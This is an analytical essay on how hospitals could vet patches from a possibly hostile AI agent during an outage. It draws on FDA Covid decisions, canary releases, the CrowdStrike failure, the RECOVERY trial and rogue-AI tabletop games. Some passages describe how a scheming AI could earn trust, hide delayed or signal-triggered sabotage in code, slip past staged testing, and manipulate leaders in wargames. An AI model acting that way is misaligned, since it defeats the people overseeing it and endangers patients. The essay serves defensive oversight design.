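Rewarding a good record makes it less informative. If the hospitals announce that 50 sound fixes will earn the agent its network access back, a hostile agent has a strong reason to supply 50, so the hospitals will learn almost nothing about the agent's intentions from those fixes. If good work earns only more work of the same kind, a hostile agent has less to gain by pretending. The rule that help never earns access therefore makes the agent's record better evidence, as well as removing a motive for causing crises.

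*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) makes a case for raising the stakes over time. In its model, the prospect of more important decisions later gives someone with a hidden motive a reason to behave well now. When the possible conflict of interest is large, the stakes should start small and grow. A larger conflict calls for a smaller start and faster growth. But in the model, the decision-maker has the hidden motive, and the total at stake is fixed. A hostile AI with control of the hospitals' network could do far more damage than its earlier help was worth. If staff expand their use of the AI in steps, they should stop at a level where they could still recover from a betrayal.

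The agent's ten fixes are still good evidence about an eleventh small fix. If the agent has an 18% chance of being hostile, and a hostile AI would sabotage only 1% of small fixes, the chance that the next one is sabotaged is about 0.2%. For the emergency patch in the earlier example, the chance is 17%, about 90 times as high, although the agent and its record are the same. The staff can reasonably keep accepting small fixes while treating the emergency patch almost as warily as they would have without the record.

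The hospitals should also keep checking the small fixes, because the agent earned its record while engineers were reading its code. At first Tan also needed Collin to accept each patch, so those patches only showed how Tan behaved when someone else had the final say. Collin still relied on them when he gave Tan the power to add code directly. Ten sound fixes justify accepting another of similar size after the same checks, for a system where failure does little harm, but they don't justify installing it unread or giving the agent administrator rights.

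## Whether checklists and review periods survive a crisis

Before the outage, the hospitals' engineers may agree to review every patch the agent sends, however good its record. That agreement can fail during the outage if tired people forget some of the checks or someone with authority tells them to skip them. Researchers have studied forgotten checks in surgical teams. Some of the best recent evidence on pressure to skip checks comes from two decisions the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made about Covid-19 in 2020. The White House pressed the agency on both, and the FDA kept to a strict standard in only one.

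### Hydroxychloroquine, authorised in a day

In a public health emergency, the FDA can let people use a medical product before it has full approval. The agency must find it reasonable to believe that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) point out in *Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* that this is a lower standard than the one for approval.

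Hydroxychloroquine is an old drug for malaria and lupus. On 19 March 2020, six days after declaring a national emergency, President Trump said it could be "a game changer" against Covid-19. On 28 March a federal agency that develops and buys emergency medicines asked the FDA to authorise it and the related drug chloroquine for certain hospital patients. The FDA did so the same day.

An FDA memo (2020) lists the evidence the agency had. Laboratory tests suggested that safe doses could stop the virus. A brief Chinese report on 100 patients described improvement with chloroquine but did not specify the comparison group. In a French survey, virus levels fell faster in 20 treated patients than in others, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned patients to the groups. But doctors knew the drugs' side effects well, and many were already prescribing them for Covid-19. Former FDA officials told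 the Pulitzer Center that the decision fell below the standard of earlier emergency authorisations for treatments. Europe's regulator wanted doctors to use the drugs only in clinical trials or national emergency programmes.

The FDA had in effect chosen to allow hydroxychloroquine first and check it later, and it made doctors responsible for reporting what happened to each patient. By late May, the national stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million courses of the drug, and the government had received reports on 1,763 patients. Nobody knew how many of the courses patients had taken, so these figures don't give a reporting rate, but the FDA acknowledged that few reports had come in. Almost a third of the patients in the reports had died, but without a comparison group, the reports could not show whether the drug had helped or harmed them.

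In RECOVERY, a British randomised trial, 25.7% of the 1,542 patients who received hydroxychloroquine died, against 23.5% of the 3,132 who received usual care. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial all but ruled out a worthwhile benefit. The FDA withdrew the authorisation on 15 June, after 79 days. Its reviewers had also re-examined the laboratory papers and found a mistake in how others had applied them. At the authorised doses, the lungs would probably contain too little of the drug to stop the virus. The FDA had relied on those papers in March, so a longer review might have caught the mistake without a trial.

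It is hard to say how much harm the authorisation itself did. American doctors prescribed 80 times as much hydroxychloroquine in March 2020 as in March 2019, according to *COVID-19 and a Tale of Three Drugs*, and people with lupus faced shortages. But March was almost over when the FDA acted. By early May, its reviewers had identified 385 cases of side effects, only five of which mentioned use under the authorisation. The president's enthusiasm probably did more to increase use of the drug than the FDA's decision did.

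### Two months of follow-up for the vaccines

In the summer of 2020, the FDA decided that companies seeking emergency authorisation for a Covid-19 vaccine would need, among other things, a median of two months' follow-up. At least half of the vaccinated people in the trial had to be at least two months past their final dose.

In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, two of the agency's vaccine officials, Krause and Gruber (2020), explained why it chose two months. Injuries that a vaccine plausibly causes generally begin within six weeks, so two months gives doctors time to notice and investigate them. Suppose a vaccine injures one person in 5,000 and the injury takes five weeks to appear. A trial with 20,000 vaccinated people would show no injuries after three weeks and about four after two months. If 100 million people then took the vaccine, it would injure 20,000 of them. The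 second month might also show whether protection was fading. Krause and Gruber presented two months as a minimum, since the FDA generally wants at least six months of safety data for a full licence.

A 2022 report by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a Democratic-led panel of the House of Representatives, describes the dispute that followed. It draws on internal messages and an interview with Stephen Hahn, then head of the FDA. In September the agency sent its formal guidance to the health department and the White House for clearance. By then the rule was clearly going to delay any authorisation until after the presidential election on 3 November. Officials objected to the two-month requirement, and on 23 September Trump called the guidance "a political move" that the White House might not approve. Hahn resisted changes, partly because press reports of them would reduce public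 trust in the vaccines.

On 6 October the FDA published the standard anyway, in an appendix to *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020), a briefing paper for its outside advisers. Hahn told the White House the paper was coming but didn't ask permission. Later that day Mark Meadows, the president's chief of staff, phoned to say the formal guidance now had approval.

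Pfizer announced its trial results on 9 November, waited 11 days for the safety data and then applied. The outside advisers met on 10 December, and the FDA authorised the vaccine the next day. Press reports said Meadows had told Hahn to resign if the authorisation did not come by that night. Pfizer had met the two-month standard by then, so the threat could have sped up only the final step.

### Why the vaccine rule held

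*Emergency Use Authorizations During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Thomson and Nachlis, 2020) argues from the hydroxychloroquine case that premature authorisation damages public trust and that the FDA should use advisory committees. The agency may have learned the same lesson, but that can't be the whole explanation. In August, two months after withdrawing its authorisation of hydroxychloroquine, it authorised blood plasma from recovered patients although government scientists had doubts about the evidence. Trump had just accused the agency of stalling. Hahn overstated the plasma's benefit at a White House press conference and then apologised.

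The vaccine rule was also easier to defend. Anyone could tell whether a trial had reached a median of two months, whereas officials could argue about whether a drug "may be effective". The FDA had also told the companies about the standard while they were designing their trials. *White House clears Food and Drug Administration coronavirus vaccine standards*, in The Washington Post, quotes Peter Marks, who led the FDA's vaccine division, as saying, "The companies know what we're expecting." The White House could delay the guidelines, but it couldn't make Pfizer apply early. BioPharma Dive reports that the companies' lobby group publicly supported the guidelines, and nine companies had pledged in September to apply only after large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective.

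The advisory committee also helped because it needed briefing papers, and the FDA could publish the rule in them when the usual route was blocked. The New York Times (2020) observed that this effectively made the guidelines official.

Two decisions by one agency cannot show which of these differences mattered most. The FDA also had months to prepare the vaccine rule, and it had more reason to be strict about a product for healthy people. Even so, the hospitals could copy the parts that seem to have helped. They could state their review period in hours, list the checks, and give both to their regulator and software suppliers before anything goes wrong. An executive who wanted to drop the rule during an outage would then have to explain that decision to the regulator and suppliers.

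### What the wait cost

Keeping to the rule probably led to more deaths. *The Simple Math of FDA Delay*, a December 2020 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argued that with two to three thousand Americans dying of Covid-19 every day, any delay to a vaccine was deadly. The economist Garett Jones later said that releasing one a few weeks earlier would probably have saved at least 100,000 American lives.

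The journalist Brendan Borrell, who wrote a book on the vaccine race, thinks this figure assumes an unrealistically early start. In a passage reprinted in Hot Air's *How many Americans died because the FDA delayed the COVID vaccines* (2022), he estimates that the rule delayed vaccination by two to three weeks at most. The few doses available would have gone mainly to nursing homes, where about 5,000 residents were dying each week in early December. If the vaccine had protected all of them at once, starting three weeks earlier would have saved 15,000. Fewer would actually have been saved, because doses were scarce and protection takes time to develop. But an earlier start might also have let everyone else be vaccinated sooner. The delay could easily have led to thousands of deaths, though Borrell calls the precise number a mystery.

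The wait protected against delayed injury, which did not appear on a scale that would have stopped the authorisation. A rule that helps only when something is wrong will usually look wasteful afterwards. Krause and Gruber also thought that a shorter wait could destroy the decision's scientific credibility. That concern was weaker in the short term. Borrell notes that supply took about four months to catch up with demand, so enough people would have been willing to take the first doses anyway.

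Marginal Revolution's *How many lives were lost because of the vaccines holdup?* (2022) quotes Borrell on a possible compromise, a "compassionate use" programme under which doctors could have prescribed the vaccines to nursing-home residents while the trials continued. The companies could still have collected all the safety data before anyone offered the vaccines to the general public. A rule for AI help could likewise set a shorter review for the few systems where an hour's delay endangers patients and keep the full review for the rest.

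### Surgical crisis checklists

In a 2013 trial by Arriaga and colleagues, 17 operating-room teams worked through 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest or severe bleeding. They had written checklists for about half of the crises and relied on memory for the rest. The teams missed 6% of the key life-saving steps with the checklists and 23% without them.

A difference that large would change the value of the hospitals' review. Suppose only one check can detect a harmful patch, and that check always works if someone does it. Engineers who forget 23% of their checks would catch 77% of such patches, and those who forget 6% would catch 94%. In the earlier calculation for suspicious staff, a four-hour review would be worth 18 units with the more forgetful engineers and 52 with the others.

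Other simulations had similar results. In one on a surgical ward, described in *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, written aids cut missed steps from 33% to 10%. But the participants in Arriaga's trial were volunteers in a simulator, and people may use a checklist less well in their own workplace. *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* describes a test of this, which staged emergencies in ordinary primary care clinics and randomly chose which teams got checklists. The checklists made no significant difference. Staff used an adrenaline injector incorrectly 76% of the time, and many teams struggled to get air into the patient's lungs. A checklist can remind people to give adrenaline, but they also have to know how to use the injector. Engineers who have never run code in isolation would have the same problem with a checklist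 that told them to do it.

Real emergencies are harder to study because nobody knows when they will happen. Evidence from actual patients comes mostly from routine surgery, where many studies have linked the World Health Organization's safety checklist to fewer deaths and complications. But results vary even there. Urbach and colleagues (2014) found that after 101 Ontario hospitals introduced surgical checklists, the death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be due to chance. Staff may also tick the boxes without doing the checks.

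### Emergency changes in IT

IT departments have a standard way to shorten their approval process in an emergency. Ordinary changes to important systems go to a change advisory board, which meets on a schedule and considers the risks, the test results and the plan for undoing the change. Emergency changes go to a smaller group, which can shorten the tests. This group might be the incident manager, the system's owner and a senior engineer, and they may ask only whether the fix stops the fault and whether staff can remove it. Afterwards, staff complete the missing records and review whether the change worked, whether it was really an emergency, and which tests they still need to run.

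Organisations rarely publish how often these changes fail, but *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) gives a rough idea of the risk in ordinary repairs. It examined a sample of fixes for faults in four large operating systems. Depending on the system, between about 15% and 24% of the fixes were themselves faulty. Developers who had never worked on the affected files wrote 27% of the faulty ones. Emergency fixes could plausibly be faulty more often, because people test them less, but they may also be smaller and simpler.

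Good figures on how often teams skip the later review are just as scarce. In medicine, doctors were supposed to send the FDA an outcome report for every patient, but it received only 1,763. Follow-up could easily lapse in IT too, because once the servers are running again, the review has to compete with other work, and the people who approved the change have little to gain from discovering that it was a mistake.

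Approval boards may also do little to prevent failed changes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reported in *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) that boards at financial firms approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some had not rejected any in 2019. Teams may have brought them only good changes, or the boards may have been a formality. The *Accelerate State of DevOps* report for 2019, a survey of technology workers, found no evidence that formal outside approval led to fewer failed changes.

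### Waiving the review of an AI's help

Suppose the hospitals normally review the agent's code for four hours using a fixed list of checks. They also need to decide what happens when someone wants to install it sooner. The table lists five rules for that, using the panel of five described earlier.

| Question | Rule | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Who may waive the review? | The incident leader and one panel member, acting together, whatever anyone senior says | One favourable case, the FDA's vaccine rule |
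| Where is the second approver? | Outside the crisis room, seeing the engineers' findings but not the agent's messages | Mixed evidence |
| What if time runs out? | The answer is no | Proposal |
| What must they write down? | Which checks they are skipping, and why waiting would be worse | Proposal, with one case suggesting its value |
| When does permission end? | After 24 hours, unless staff have done the skipped checks and the panel renews it | Proposal |

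The FDA's experience suggests that the people who understand the evidence should have the authority to decide, and that it should be hard for their superiors to take that authority back. Hahn told the House panel that the agency needed more independence from the health department, because others could reverse its scientific decisions. A hospital's chief executive should still be able to change the waiver rule, but only between emergencies.

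The FDA's emergency decisions make the case for a second approver look stronger than it is. Its outside experts met in public before it authorised the Pfizer vaccine, whereas it authorised hydroxychloroquine on the day of the request. But a panel member who approves everything, as some of the financial firms' boards did, adds delay without protection. The approver therefore needs to know the system and have the results of specific checks to judge. Rehearsals with planted faulty patches can test panel members as well as engineers.

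The default matters most when reviews often run late. Suppose three reviews in ten are unfinished after four hours. In the earlier model, installing an unchecked patch at that point is worth −136 units to suspicious staff. Their policy is therefore worth −10 units on average if they install patches whose reviews are unfinished, and about 31 if they refuse them. Trusting staff, who put the chance of harm at 5%, do worse by refusing, but only by about 8 units. Refusal is the safer default because an agent can spend months lowering staff's suspicion. With that default, an agent also gains nothing by offering its code too late for anyone to read. The overheating reactor would still need the exception described earlier.

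Written reasons let other people find mistakes. *Transparency too little, too late?* argues that the FDA's lack of openness about hydroxychloroquine in March prevented outsiders from checking its judgement. When the agency's own reviewers re-examined the argument about doses, they found it failed. Neither FDA decision shows whether having to write a reason makes people waive rules less often. For the hospitals, a few sentences would be enough, provided the reason for hurrying comes from a source other than the agent.

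An expiry date would have forced the FDA to reconsider hydroxychloroquine sooner. The authorisation had no fixed end date other than the end of the emergency. If it had lapsed after 30 days, the agency would have had to decide again on 27 April. By then the main American society of infectious disease doctors had rated the evidence "very low", and the FDA itself had just warned about dangerous heart rhythms. The agency might still have renewed the authorisation, but it would have had a reason to end it seven weeks earlier than it did.

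An expiry date could also get people to complete the later review. If permission to keep the agent's patch ends after a day unless someone files the results of the skipped checks, the staff who depend on the patch will want those checks done. As with the panel's other renewals, this works only if engineers are already working on a replacement.

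## Adopting help in small, reversible steps

An expiry date limits how long the hospitals depend on the agent's patch. To limit the damage the patch could do, the hospitals can also adopt it in stages, installing it on a few servers first and on more only if nothing goes wrong. Staged adoption is good at catching honest mistakes but poor at catching some kinds of deliberate harm.

### Five steps, each with a reason to stop

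Google's *Canarying Releases* describes how software engineers install a change on a few machines first, called canaries, and compare them with the rest. Suppose the hospitals have 200 servers and the agent's patch has passed review. Staff could write down the limits before installing anything, then proceed as follows.

| Step | What staff do | When they stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolated copy | Run the patch on a copy of one server, with invented patient records and no network | A test fails, or the code tries something the repair doesn't need |
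| 2. Expendable servers | Install it on four servers picked at random, and practise removing it from one | That server doesn't return to its earlier state |
| 3. Waiting | Leave it running for an hour, or for one full cycle of the servers' work if that is longer | At once, if a server damages a record or contacts an unfamiliar machine |
| 4. Comparison | Compare the patched servers with untouched ones | The patched servers crash as often as the others, or their errors exceed the agreed limit |
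| 5. Widening | Repeat steps 3 and 4 with 20 servers, then 150 | Any of the reasons above, after which staff remove the patch everywhere |

If the results are still unclear when the time is up, the patch goes no further. *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide from the American agencies CISA and FBI and Australia's ACSC, also recommends something like an emergency stop button, so that a bad update can be halted without calling a meeting.

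Staff need the untouched servers to compare against, because crashes can stop for other reasons, such as fewer people using the system at night. They also need to check the patched servers separately, because the overall error rate can hide a fault. In Google's example, a new version fails 20% of the requests it receives but handles only 5% of the traffic. The overall error rate is then 1%, which engineers could easily mistake for normal variation.

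The comparison can mislead if both groups share a database, because a bad patch may slow both equally, so Google recommends fixed limits as well as comparisons. Its arithmetic also leaves out harms other than outages, such as data leaks. One patched server that holds an administrator's password could expose all 200, so the first four should hold no passwords to anything else.

Even a clean comparison shows only that the patch stops the crashes, not that it does nothing else.

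### How one file crashed 8.5 million computers

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which criminals exploited with fake repairs, began with an update that skipped these stages. CrowdStrike's program watches computers for signs of attack. According to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the program already went first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the small files that defined what the program looked for went straight to every compatible machine that was online.

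CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a software version released that February, which could monitor messages between programs on a computer. Its definition listed 21 pieces of data for each message, but the software supplied only 20. This did no harm as long as the files accepted any value in the 21st position, because the software never had to read that position. On 19 July, a new file required a specific value there. The software tried to read the missing 21st item, and Windows crashed.

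The faulty design had passed several checks. Developers had run 12 automated test cases, all of which accepted anything in the 21st position, as did the file they used for a stress test in March. Four real files then worked without trouble in March and April. In July an automatic validator examined the new file but found nothing wrong, because it relied on the definition, which specified 21 items.

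Nobody ran the July file in the program before release. The crash came as soon as Windows next reported a message of the relevant kind, so a test on a single machine would probably have revealed the fault. CrowdStrike says it released the file because of the tests in March, its trust in the validator and the success of the earlier files. Much as with the agent's ten sound fixes, the company relied on a good record instead of testing the new file.

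Less than 1% of all Windows computers crashed, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). If the first stage had covered one in a thousand of those machines, and CrowdStrike had waited long enough to notice the crashes before going further, about 8,500 would have crashed. It took ten days for about 99% of the usual number of machines to come back online.

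CrowdStrike has since required a test of every new file, not just the first of each type. It releases a file that passes to a canary group and then to successively larger groups, pausing after each to collect data. Customers can also choose when and where they receive these files. The company had designed this kind of file for responding quickly to new threats, which may be why it didn't release them in stages before. But an exemption for urgent updates can easily end up covering routine ones, and the July file was part of regular operations, meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques.

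### Treating patients and learning at the same time

Adopting help in stages is useful only if people learn something at each stage, and in an emergency they may feel there is no time for that. In the spring of 2020, doctors disagreed about whether to give Covid-19 patients steroids such as dexamethasone, which reduce inflammation. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2020) note that many guidelines advised against steroids, while China recommended them for severe cases. In some groups of patients, as many as half received them. Thousands of people were being treated with or without steroids, and nobody was learning which was better.

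In RECOVERY, the British trial that also tested hydroxychloroquine, researchers learned which drugs worked by comparing patients as they were being treated. They began writing the plan on 9 March and enrolled the first patient on 19 March, nine days before American regulators authorised hydroxychloroquine. A computer randomly assigned patients to usual care, either alone or with one of the drugs, with two patients in usual care alone for each one on dexamethasone. The researchers announced the dexamethasone result on 16 June, 89 days after the first patient joined.

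Of the 2,104 patients assigned to dexamethasone, 22.9% died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 given usual care. The benefit was largest for patients on ventilators, of whom 29.3% died with the drug and 41.4% without it, or about one fewer death for every eight patients. Among those who needed no oxygen, 17.8% died with the drug and 14.0% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Withholding steroids from everyone would therefore have led to many avoidable deaths, though giving them to everyone might also have caused some.

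Without random assignment, doctors tend to give a new drug to particular kinds of patients, often the sickest. Engineers would do something similar if they put the patch on the servers that were crashing most. Choosing the servers at random avoids this and also keeps the agent from predicting which ones the engineers will watch.

The people running RECOVERY also needed a way to decide when to stop. An independent committee looked at the results every two weeks, but the researchers running the trial could not see them. Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues (2022), in *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*, explain that the committee had no rigid stopping rule but wanted evidence strong enough to change treatment worldwide. For a treatment that helped, its members took this to mean a fall in deaths of at least 3 to 3.5 standard errors (a standard error is the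 typical size of a chance fluctuation).

They set the bar high because each extra look at the data raises the risk of mistaking chance for a real effect. A useless drug will appear to differ from usual care by at least two standard errors about 5% of the time in a single look, but nearly 20% of the time over ten looks. If the bar is three standard errors, the risk over ten looks is below 3%. Engineers who check the servers every five minutes have the same problem, and will eventually see a difference that is only due to chance.

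The committee also came under pressure to stop too soon. On 22 May 2020 a non-randomised study of hospital records linked hydroxychloroquine to a 34% higher death rate. Britain's drug regulator told RECOVERY to immediately stop giving the drug to new patients. After reviewing the trial's data over a holiday weekend, the committee persuaded the regulator to let it continue. The researchers announced the trial's result on 5 June, the same day the hospital-records study was retracted. The hospitals could separate these roles too, so that the person judging the comparison isn't the one whose servers are down.

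RECOVERY needed thousands of patients to detect a modest effect, such as a fall in deaths from 20% to 16%. The hospitals could test the patch on far fewer servers. If an unpatched server has an even chance of crashing within an hour, four patched servers will all survive that hour about 6% of the time even if the patch does nothing, while 20 will all survive about once in a million tries.

### What 300 uses without a failure show

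It takes more trials to show that something rarely fails. Suppose staff have used a patch 300 times without a failure. The rule of three divides 3 by the number of uses, so staff can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might think it never happened.

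The rule comes from finding the highest failure rate at which a clean record would not be surprising. If each use fails with probability r, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the exact formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*. For 300 uses the limit is 0.99%, so the shortcut is very close. For ten uses the limit is 26%, so even if the agent's faults were purely random, ten sound fixes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of one in four.

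The calculation assumes that each use is a separate trial with the same chance of failure, and that staff would notice a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm and how long they followed patients before accepting that there was none. With software, 300 identical servers doing identical work may count as only one trial, because whatever crashes one will crash them all.

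The CrowdStrike fault shows how badly the rule can fail even without an adversary. If a million machines had run the spring files without crashing, the rule would have put the risk at no more than three in a million. Yet the July file crashed nearly every machine that ran it. The earlier uses had never touched the 21st item, so they hadn't tested the part that failed.

A hostile AI can deliberately write code whose harm doesn't show up in early trials. If the code does nothing harmful before 1 January, 300 trials in December will all succeed, just as they would with harmless code, so they can't help tell the two apart. The code might also wait for a signal, such as a patient record with an oddly spelled name. Or it might count how many servers are running it and act only when it is on nearly all of them, so each successful stage would bring the hospitals closer to the harm.

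The security researcher Dan Geer, in a column for USENIX (2015), similarly argues that a day without a major attack on the internet makes the next one no less likely, only more surprising. His example is from September 2001, when a fast-spreading virus called Nimda was installing back doors on computers across the world. Anyone could have used those back doors to send out an older virus, still available, that made modems call 911 repeatedly. This would have jammed emergency lines across the United States, but nobody thought of it.

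Staff can make each kind of waiting harder. They can set the clock forward a year on the isolated copy, though careful code may check the date in other ways. They can block the patched servers from the internet, which stops outside signals except those that arrive in ordinary records. They can also leave the last 50 servers permanently unpatched, so that if the code acts once it is on 150 servers, the hospitals will still have 50 working servers for dispensing drugs.

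### Help that staff can take back

Staging suits software best, because staff can install it on a few machines and usually remove it later. However, CISA, the FBI and ACSC warn that updates need extra care in planning when software cannot automatically reverse them.

Staging helps less with dangerous information, because staff can't unlearn it the way they can correct a false diagnosis. If the agent explains how to make a poison from drugs in the hospital's stores, showing the explanation to three people instead of thirty only slows its spread. The important decision comes before anyone reads it.

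A restart plan already comes in steps, so it is well suited to being adopted in stages. Physical designs vary more in how well they suit this approach. The hospitals could build one drug cabinet to the agent's design, use it for a month and scrap it. They couldn't build 2% of a new hospital wing to see whether it stands up, though they could test a model or a sample of the materials. If the design were for a microbe that cleans water pipes, even a small trial could be irreversible, because the microbe might reproduce and spread.

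If staff let the agent act directly, they could have it repair one server that has no connection to the others. This limits the damage it could do, but as with the agent's small fixes, a good result is weak evidence of what it would do with access to the whole network.

### What staging costs in time

In the earlier calculation, a four-hour review was worth 44 units to suspicious staff. Suppose they then run the patch on four servers for an hour and on 20 servers for another hour, and count no benefit until it reaches most of the network. The extra two hours lose 10 units if the patch is genuine. If a harmful patch passes review but staff detect the harm on the first four servers, it does 20 units of damage instead of 1,000.

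Review followed by staging would be worth about 56 units if the harm from all such patches appeared that early, and 36, less than review alone, if none of it did. Staging improves on review alone here if at least 41% of the harm that review misses appears in the first stage. It helps more when the possible loss is larger. If the possible loss is 3,200 units, review alone is worth nothing, but adding the stages raises the value to about 23 even if only half of the missed harm appears early.

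Larger steps save time. If the hospitals doubled the number of patched servers each time, from four to eight and so on, they would need six waits instead of two to reach 150. The extra waits would catch some problems on fewer machines but keep most servers crashing for four more hours.

Staff can do much of the work before an emergency, such as building the isolated copy, practising removal and agreeing on limits. RECOVERY started quickly partly because its designers copied a simple trial of heart attack treatments from the 1980s. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* explains that the earlier trial succeeded because enrolling a patient took busy hospitals very little work. British regulators also helped by taking only days to grant approvals that could take months or even years, according to *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding*.

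Testing several fixes at once can also save time. RECOVERY compared patients on each of four drugs with largely the same group of patients in usual care, although there were fewer new patients to divide among the drugs as the first wave faded. Google advises against overlapping canaries because one change can distort the results of another. The hospitals could still compare the agent's patch with their engineers' own, as long as the servers running one patch don't share a database with those running the other.

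Staff can also begin with servers that are already down, where a failed repair would do little further harm. Google describes another method, which sends copies of real requests to a test machine and discards its answers. This tests the patch on realistic work without affecting any patient. Some faults appear only during a particular job, such as the nightly backup or the monthly accounts. Staff can find these sooner by running the job early on the isolated copy.

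## What exercises about rogue AI show about vetting

In a tabletop exercise, players talk through an imagined crisis while a facilitator tells them what happens next. AI companies and governments now use such exercises to prepare for a rogue AI. *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), an Axios story reprinted by Ya Libnan, reported in October 2026 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately playing out catastrophes caused by AI. Research organisations publish more about their exercises. RAND had run its AI crisis scenarios 52 times by October 2025, according to team member Girven.

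### Four runs of Robot Insurgency

Over two months beginning in spring 2025, RAND ran a two-hour scenario called Robot Insurgency with each of four groups. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on the National Security Council. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) lists 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

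In the first of two turns, unknown attackers have hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories.

All four groups wanted to know who was responsible before they chose a response, because the best response to one culprit ruled out the best response to another. If China had launched the attack, they would prepare to confront it around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had, they would need China's help to lock down networks. But finding out could take too long. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on its Societal Warfare games describes seven later exercises about a Chinese influence campaign, in which players struggled to identify the source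 in time to act.

The Robot Insurgency players partly avoided the problem by looking for steps they would not regret whoever the attacker was, such as strengthening the defences of power stations and isolating data centres that might be infected. The hospital staff could similarly act first on those of their agent's suggestions that would be worth following even if the agent were hostile.

The players also wanted a detailed plan, written before the crisis, for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised machines. They thought the United States had not yet done the thinking needed to write one.

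Players also asked for a way to analyse AI models quickly. Many pointed out that most people who can do this are employed by AI companies, so the government might need to partner with those companies. But the company that best understands a rogue agent may be the one that built it, and it would have reasons to play down its own part. Officials would then have to vet the company's help as well as the AI's.

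The rogue AI in this scenario never communicated. Players had to guess what it wanted, and said they needed to understand its motives better before they could talk to it. All four groups wanted to attack it, and their options ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Since the AI made no offers, the exercise cannot show whether the players would have accepted one. RAND could test this by adding one message to the second turn, in which the AI offers to restore power to Los Angeles within the hour.

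The players came closest to discussing whether to trust an AI's help when they talked about defence. In every group, at least some players argued that only AI could defend against attacks by AI, and they wanted plans for developing and deploying it rapidly. Smith and colleagues do not list any checks that the defending AI would have to pass before it was deployed. One group worried that the rogue AI had compromised the world's phone and data networks. If so, the rogue AI might also have reached the computers that ran the defending AI.

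This problem is likely to come up outside exercises. Axios reported that most cybersecurity professionals see AI as the only way to counter the harm people could do with freely downloadable models.

### Relying on the developer's own assessment

RAND has since combined the results of 26 games, played between June 2025 and February 2026, about how people might lose technical control of AI. The games used five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise and Remote Control. A similar RAND report covers 17 games with European players or settings. Both reports collect the issues, capabilities and plans that players thought would matter. These are informed opinions about what responders would need, but they don't show how people treat help when an AI offers it.

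Three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France dealt more directly with vetting. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members at each session. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had no reliable way to assess the model's risks itself, so it depended on information the developer volunteered, which might be biased.

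The officials in the scenario had their own bias to overcome. Their government had publicly backed and funded the developer, so acting against it meant admitting a failure. A hospital director who chose the agent and defended its cost to the board would be in a similar position. The director would have a motive to believe that the agent had malfunctioned, and perhaps to accept its patch as proof. This is another reason to have people outside the crisis room approve an AI's help.

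The second turn introduced an equally capable rival model with few safeguards that anyone could download for free. The government lost its influence over FlowGPT's developer. Bargaining with a supplier for information works only while the supplier controls the system.

Afterwards, the officials wanted independent experts who could evaluate AI models. They also wanted agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis because, without any, they had spent time debating what they were facing. Officials could use public funding and government contracts to demand more information from developers. The hospitals could do the same by requiring the agent's supplier, in its contract, to hand over complete activity records within an hour of a request.

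RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on economic and social disruption, which covers a different set of 26 games, also recommends that governments evaluate leading AI systems themselves instead of relying on what companies report. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but RAND ran both sets of exercises with the same basic method, and people who attend such events probably already share many assumptions.

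### Games in which a person plays the AI

When a person plays the AI in an exercise, the AI can talk, bargain and lie. The best-known games of this kind grew out of *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems help build their own successors until they surpass people by the end of 2027. The forecast describes two endings, and players try to find others.

Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI in a game with about a dozen people. Others played the US president and the president's chief of staff, and one person played the entire AI safety community. Each half-hour round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values and got an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

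Adler admits that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's. Players who saw through a human's tricks might still be fooled by a much cleverer AI, but it would be worrying if a human could fool them in an afternoon.

In another of these games, the AIs did gain influence by being useful. Once the AIs were capable enough, every important leader needed AI advisers to keep up with the others, and the AIs exploited the leaders' quarrels for their own ends. The American AI companies had tested their systems mainly for flagrant misbehaviour. The AI in this game wanted power but had some ethical limits, so it would not have done most of what the tests looked for. Engineers would make the same mistake if they searched the hospital agent's patch only for errors.

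The AIs won that game easily. The humans easily won an earlier game with a similar set-up, in which a cautious US government led an international pause in AI development. The pause may have made the difference, but the games may also have differed in who played, what goals the AI had and how persuasive its player was. One person who took part in both doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the games. If they aren't, AI advisers would be less dangerous than the result suggests.

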